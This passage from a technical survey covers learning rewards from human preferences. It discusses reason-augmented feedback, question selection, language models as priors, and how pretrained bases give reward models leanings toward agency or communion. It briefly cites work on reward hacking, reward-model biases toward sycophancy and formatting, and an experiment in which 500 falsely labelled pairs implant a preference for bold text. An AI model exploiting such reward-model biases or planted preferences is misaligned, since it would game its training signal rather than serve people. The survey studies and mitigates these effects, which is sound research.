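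*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* builds a method called ReCouPLe on this idea. A trainable network turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(\tau)$. A fixed language model turns the task description and the person's reason into lists of the same length, $t$ and $\rho$. The reward is $\varphi(\tau) \cdot t$. ReCouPLe splits $\varphi(\tau)$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder,

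$$\varphi_{\parallel} = \frac{\varphi \cdot \rho}{\lVert\rho\rVert^2}\,\rho, \qquad \varphi_{\perp} = \varphi - \varphi_{\parallel},$$

which splits the reward into $r_{\parallel} = \varphi_{\parallel} \cdot t$ and $r_{\perp} = \varphi_{\perp} \cdot t$. The training loss has three parts:

- A Bradley–Terry loss uses $r_{\parallel}$ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice.
- A consistency loss keeps the remainder from explaining it. The strict version penalises $\big(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2$. The looser version only pushes the difference in $r_{\parallel}$ to be larger than the difference in $r_{\perp}$, and also fits the total reward to the choices.
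- A further penalty limits the share of the reward that $r_{\parallel}$ can take, so that the remainder doesn't vanish.

The main test used simulated tasks in which a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, all with the same reason, that the cube is larger. The colours were then swapped for evaluation. In a second test, the rewards were trained on three other tasks, with 2,000 comparisons per task and varied reasons, and evaluated on the unseen pick-and-place task from the previous section. The table gives the share of comparisons that each reward predicted correctly, averaged over three seeds.

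| Method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped | Unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one task at a time | 54% | 83% | – |
| Bradley–Terry, all tasks together | 60% | 82% | 55% |
| Reasons as an additional prediction target | 62% | 80% | 55% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82% | 94% | 66% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63% | 81% | 63% |

With the original colours, every method scored at least 94% on the cube tasks. Without the consistency loss, ReCouPLe's average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%, so most of the benefit came from stopping other features from explaining the choice. The strict version still scored 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. The 66% on the unseen task is an improvement, but guessing would score 50%, so it's a weak basis for training a robot.

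The words alone don't separate size from colour. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have placed redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfied the whole loss. ReCouPLe avoids this because the same reason has to explain choosing red cubes in one task and blue cubes in the other, and only size explains both. The reason shows which comparisons share a cause, but the comparisons must still vary enough to identify it.

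A program generated all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tasks each reason fully explained the preference. People usually give only the main reason. Someone who prefers route A to route B "because it keeps off the wet floor" may also have valued the two minutes that B saves, but the strict version would push the reward for time towards zero. The looser version leaves more room for unstated reasons, though it did little better than the baselines on the cube tasks.

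There is some evidence from real people. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) asked ten participants to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Participants watched one trajectory and said how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove", instead of comparing two. The method adds the vector for that phrase to the vector for the trajectory to represent an imagined better trajectory, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to score it above the original. It also assumes that people mention the most useful change first, so the imagined trajectory should score higher than those that other phrases would have produced.

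Each participant gave 20 answers with each method. The language method's survey scores were 23.9% higher on average than those for ordinary comparisons, and answers took 11.3% less time, even counting the time spent typing. Nine participants found language time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but more participants found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for language). Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that the method could handle feedback only about objects in its training data.

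### Choosing what to ask

Step 3 of MAPLE sorts questions by the score

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - \max\big(P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid w),\; P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid w)\big)\big],$$

which is the chance that the person picks the worse trajectory, averaged over the candidate weights. This favours questions that the person finds hard. In the earlier example where a wet metre was as bad as either 30 or 90 seconds of delay, choosing between one minute and one wet metre scores 0.38. The choice between six minutes and six wet metres, which is far more informative, scores only 0.05.

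This probably explains why the simulated person could answer 64% of random routing questions but only 43% of those with the highest scores. Screening by a language model raised the latter figure to 58%. Mahmud and colleagues prove that screening can help only if the model does better than chance, meaning that the share of answerable questions it accepts and the share of unanswerable ones it rejects add up to more than 1. For routing, the sum was 1.34 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.95 for Mistral-7B.

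Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use information gain instead, and have the language model write the questions:

1. The model lists hypotheses about what the person wants. The method discards any hypothesis under which the model gives an earlier answer a probability below a threshold, and weights the rest equally.
2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, the model gives the probability of every answer under every hypothesis. The method calculates the information gain, asks the best question, and returns to the first step.

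A test of BED-LLM on film preferences used 200 simulated users. OpenAI's o3 wrote each user's profile from a real person's film ratings. Another language model played that user, answered five questions, and rated ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model simply told to ask informative questions. The gain was smaller than in the guessing game Twenty Questions, where BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average. Since language models both answered the questions and rated the films, the experiment gives little evidence about real people, who may contradict themselves or like films that don't fit their profile.

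Choosing questions by information gain also can't reveal a possibility that every hypothesis leaves out. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Was this person born in Antarctica?", which has almost no value because every hypothesis predicts the answer "no". A language model can therefore recreate the warehouse problem from the previous section. If it lists ten plausible building managers who all want parcels delivered, the robot never asks whether a delivery is worth making.

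### Can text supply the normative assumptions?

As an earlier section explained, Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour can't determine what someone wants unless the learner adds normative assumptions about how people turn goals into actions. Nobody has managed to write these assumptions down in full. The case for language models is that people have written them down piecemeal, in descriptions of each other's motives, mistakes and regrets, and that a model trained on this text can apply them to a new situation.

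The poker player Alice may have called Bob's bet to win money or to flatter him by losing. If a language model is told that they are strangers in a tournament with a large prize, it will probably answer that she wants the money. If Bob is her new boss and they are playing for pennies, flattery becomes more plausible. Most readers would make the same judgements, and the model doesn't need a programmed rule about bosses to make them.

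The impossibility result still applies, because writing is behaviour too. A population that did and wrote the opposite of what it wanted would produce the same text as a sincere population with the opposite goals. Designers who use a language model's answer as evidence of someone's goals are assuming that people mostly mean what they write. This assumption is much easier to defend than a complete list of human biases, but it is still normative, and the designers have to supply it.

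There are also practical objections. The first is that a language model may guess badly when a person's wishes are unusual. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, had GPT-4 guess the hidden preference behind a set of demonstrations. For widely shared preferences, such as keeping away from hot objects, robots that used the guesses tended to do better than those that didn't, although the difference was significant in only four of nine tasks. They then asked 12 people about personal matters, such as their favourite food, and robots did better when the system asked the person than when it relied on the model's best guess.

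The system of Peng and colleagues asks the user when the model spreads its probability over many guesses, as it tended to do for the personal preferences. This rule is sensible, but it misses people with unusual preferences that the model doesn't predict. On a ward where staff want the robot to pass slowly, the model might give "faster is better" a probability of 95%. If the other 5% were spread over a few guesses, the remaining uncertainty would be at most about half a bit. That is well below the system's threshold of 1, so it wouldn't ask.

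Instructions can be ambiguous even when the person is typical. "I don't mind waiting a bit" could mean a penalty of 0.1 or 0.9 points per minute. If each wet metre loses one point and route A is closed, the robot should take the slow dry route C under the lower penalty and the wet short cut B under the higher one. Rankings can correct a wrong interpretation here, because the manager only has to compare B with C.

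The answer also depends on which language model the designers use. In HomeGrid, the extra cost ranged from 0.55 to 3.90 across five language models tested with the same simulated people. Developers' choices of training text and fine-tuning therefore become part of the prior. The next section covers how this affects reward models.

A language model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to how often it is right. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 guesses from a model partway through a game of Twenty Questions, most named one of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, although many other people also fit the answers. In another game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks after learning that the person was male. Without the steps that discard contradictory guesses and encourage varied ones, GPT-4o's success rate at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%.

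*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving the language model a smaller role. The model phrases questions and interprets replies, while an explicit probability distribution tracks what the user wants, starting from a prior based on a national survey of investors. In simulated portfolio choices, this led to better early recommendations than using a language model alone. Designers can check a survey-based prior against the survey, which they can't do with a number that a language model produces. But few fields have such a survey, and there is probably none about delivery robots.

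### A guess about parcels

Suppose a language model gives odds of 99 to 1 that the manager wants parcels delivered, so that the weights are $(10, -1, -1)$ rather than $(-10, -1, -1)$. The guess is almost certainly right, and a robot that starts with it is far more useful than one that treats both possibilities as equally likely. But rankings of A, B and C provide no evidence for or against this guess, just as they would provide none about a designer's prior on parcels. An explanation such as "A is better because it's dry" doesn't help either, since it is about floors.

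The designers can ask the manager to compare A with D, the run that ends at once in the depot. If the manager prefers A, the odds that parcels are wanted rise to more than 100 million to one. If the manager prefers D, the probability falls from 99% to about 20%, because a Bradley–Terry judge with the first weights would give that answer only 0.25% of the time. If the designers had used the odds of 250 million to one from MAPLE's formula with $\beta_\ell = 1$, the manager would have to prefer D four times in a row before the robot concluded that it should stop delivering.

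## How do a pretrained model's leanings enter a reward learned from preferences?

In the previous section, designers chose to consult a language model and could read its answers. Most reward models for language systems contain a prior of this kind even when nobody chose to add one, because developers build them from a pretrained language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text before developers train it on comparisons.

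We can treat a response as a short trajectory. The prompt is the initial state, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. A language model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of numbers $z(x, y)$, which it normally uses to predict the next token. To get a reward model, developers swap the part that predicts tokens for new weights $w$ with random starting values, so that

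$$r(x, y) = w \cdot z(x, y).$$

They then adjust both $w$ and the network that computes $z$ to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss.

This reward has the same form as the delivery robot's, except that nobody picked the features. If the pretrained network represents two responses similarly, raising the reward of one also raises the reward of the other. Where the comparisons give no evidence about some difference between responses, the reward for that difference depends on the weights the network started with.

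Training changes the pretrained features. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons. The models predicted 72% of held-out choices correctly, but only 64% when the pretrained features stayed fixed. The pretrained network is therefore a starting point, like the one Hejna and Sadigh learned from earlier robot tasks, although nobody chose the pretrained network for its resemblance to the new task.

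### Same comparisons, different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of this starting point. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data.

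At each size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on conversations with an assistant was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. This weakens the earlier idea of measuring uncertainty by how much several trained reward models disagree, because models with the same pretrained base can share its errors.

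### Freedom and love

Random seeds push rewards in directions that nobody can predict. The choice of base model seems to have a more consistent effect.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to look for this influence. A one-token response is a trajectory with a single step, so a computer can score every possible one. There are about 256,000 for reward models based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "love" highest. A Llama-based one, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, scored variants of "freedom" highest.

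In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds more widely, using ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They used a word list that psychologists had compiled and validated. Some of its words concern agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and others concern communion, relationships with other people ("friends", "family"). For the main test, they scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

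For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. This suggests that the models weren't simply giving high scores to familiar words, since that would favour the same words in both cases. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two families still overlapped a lot.

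Across the whole vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families had more communion words than agency words in the top ten, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models.

A second list, of moral words, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing, so it's hard to call this a preference for authority.

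### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten public models differ in their training data and methods as well as their base, so Christian and colleagues looked at the underlying language models. In the smallest Gemma 2 and a small Llama 3.2, the probabilities of agency and communion words followed the same pattern before and after the developers trained the models to follow instructions.

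They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. In theory, fine-tuning a model $\pi_1$ on a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_1$, produces a model $\pi_2$ with

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\kappa r(x, y)},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means a weaker penalty. Rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\kappa} \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

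Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other, up to a constant for each prompt.

The raw logarithm is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weight it by the token's average probability under the two models, $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\log\frac{q}{p}.$$

If a token's probability rises from 20% to 60%, the token scores 0.44. If it rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the logarithm of the probability ratio is over six times as large, but the score is almost zero.

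For the step from the small Gemma to the small Llama, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 with a Llama 3 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### What more comparisons changed

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the same small Llama and Gemma models, with identical comparisons and settings. They used the Skywork data set, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons drawn from Unified Feedback.

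In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, while a gap remained. Across the runs, the amount of data mattered more than its source, which made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference between these two base models.

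That number doesn't apply to other base models. In an exploratory run, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork, and after about 100,000 comparisons the model still differed from both others. The runs also tracked only one contrast between values, on a prompt about the greatest thing ever, in models with two or three billion parameters.

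In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) similarly found that differences between base models persisted through fine-tuning. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference data sets with two algorithms, and measured how the models balanced honesty against kindness when judging, say, a friend's cake. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training.

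The longest training in Christian and colleagues' comparison was not their own. They included public Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models from Yang and colleagues, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a striking gap between them. However, Yang and colleagues' method keeps the part of the network that predicts tokens and minimises

$$(1 - \alpha) L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{text}},$$

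where $L_{\text{text}}$ rewards the network for still being able to generate text. This may preserve the base model's leanings, so the result can't tell us what 630,000 comparisons would do under ordinary training.

The text loss raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 73% to 80% with 400,000 comparisons, and from 70% to 79% with 40,000. Pretraining supplies useful knowledge about what makes an answer good, but developers who preserve that knowledge may also preserve the pretrained model's leaning toward freedom or love.

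### Why the gap might persist

There are at least three possible explanations: training is slow, the comparisons don't test the difference, or something holds the network near its starting point. A simplified model shows how they differ. Suppose the features are fixed and a single weight $a$ sets how much better agency words score than communion words. It starts at $a_0$, which depends on the base model, and the comparisons favour a value $a^*$. Near the best fit, a training step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ by about

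$$-\eta\big[\lambda(a - a^*) + \rho(a - a_0)\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the curvature of the average loss, which is zero if no comparison tests the weight, and $\rho$ is the strength of any regularization towards the weight's starting value.

Two reward models with different bases but the same data have the same $a^*$ and $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0$, the gap between them never closes. If $\lambda$ is small but positive and nothing pulls the models back toward their bases ($\rho = 0$), the gap closes slowly. If $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are both positive, it shrinks to a fraction $\rho/(\lambda + \rho)$ of its original size and stays there, so half the gap remains when $\lambda = \rho$.

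If both terms are averages over the data, as they are in Yang and colleagues' loss, more comparisons of the same kind don't change that fraction. The pull's relative influence therefore doesn't fade as evidence accumulates, unlike that of an ordinary Bayesian prior. Their text loss doesn't directly pull the weights towards their starting values, but it could have a similar effect.

In the Skywork runs, the gap narrowed for a while and then stopped narrowing. Slow training alone doesn't explain this well, unless the steps became too small to matter. A pull towards the pretrained starting point would. Christian and colleagues used no text loss, but they used low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the network can change. The gap could also have several parts, only some of which the comparisons test.

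The effect of data size is also hard to interpret, because the larger sets may have helped partly by making training longer. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 16, so 13,000 comparisons meant about 1,600 training steps, and 106,000 comparisons meant about 13,000 steps.

There is some evidence that untested differences are a large part of the problem. As calculated in an earlier section, about ten answers can overturn prior odds of 99 to 1 when every answer bears on the question, so a need for 100,000 suggests that few of those answers did. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that a direct test needs little data. They added about 500 pairs, 0.7% of the training data, in which the two responses were identical except for bold type, and labelled the bold one as better. The resulting reward model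 preferred bold text 89% of the time, compared with 49% for one trained without these pairs.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two widely used preference datasets. The chosen and rejected responses mostly took similar stances on topics such as immigration and differed in style, so the data have low connectivity (defined in an earlier section) with respect to values. Training language models on these datasets usually changed the models' stances little. The researchers then used another language model to write 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting responses were marked as preferred, training on these pairs with DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, raised the probability of a response supporting immigration by 0.53.

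The same pairs changed almost nothing with PPO, which trains a reward model first and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. The study therefore supports both explanations, untested differences and a pull towards the starting point, though it measured language models and not reward models.

A cleaner experiment would train reward models from Llama, Gemma and Qwen on a few hundred direct comparisons between agency and communion answers, with and without limits on how far training can move the network from its starting point. If the gap between the models closed quickly in both cases, missing comparisons would be its main cause. A closed gap would show that the starting point no longer matters, but the models could still all have learned the same mistake from the data.

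### Deciding what counts as a bias

The direct way to remove a bias is to add comparisons that test it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked people which version they preferred. On average, four reward models scored the less popular version higher in 39.4% of these pairs.

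The researchers then took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with almost no change in overall benchmark accuracy. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often, so the training corrected preferences that weren't excessive.

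Li and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier to predict a named attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal features. It penalises the reward model for features that make this prediction possible. On the data with false labels for formatting, DIR cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 51% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 52%. Deleting the false pairs worked about as well on formatting but gave lower accuracy on all four parts of a benchmark.

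DIR lowered the correlation between answer length and reward only from 0.53 to 0.47. It isn't obvious what the correlation should be, since longer answers often contain more useful information and a correlation of zero could also be a mistake.

Both methods need a designer to name the bias first. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by building the reward from non-negative factors, with an explicit prior that favours having only a few active. They hope spurious factors will drop out, but a value that matters in only a few comparisons could drop out too.

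People can fairly easily agree that bold type shouldn't make an answer count as better. It's harder to agree on how to weigh agency against communion, because people care about both and differ in how much. Moving a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model to the midpoint between them would remove the models' disagreement, but there is no reason to think the midpoint is correct. Designers could instead ask people to compare advice that stresses independence with advice that stresses family, but they would have to decide whose answers to collect and what the reward model should do where those people disagree.
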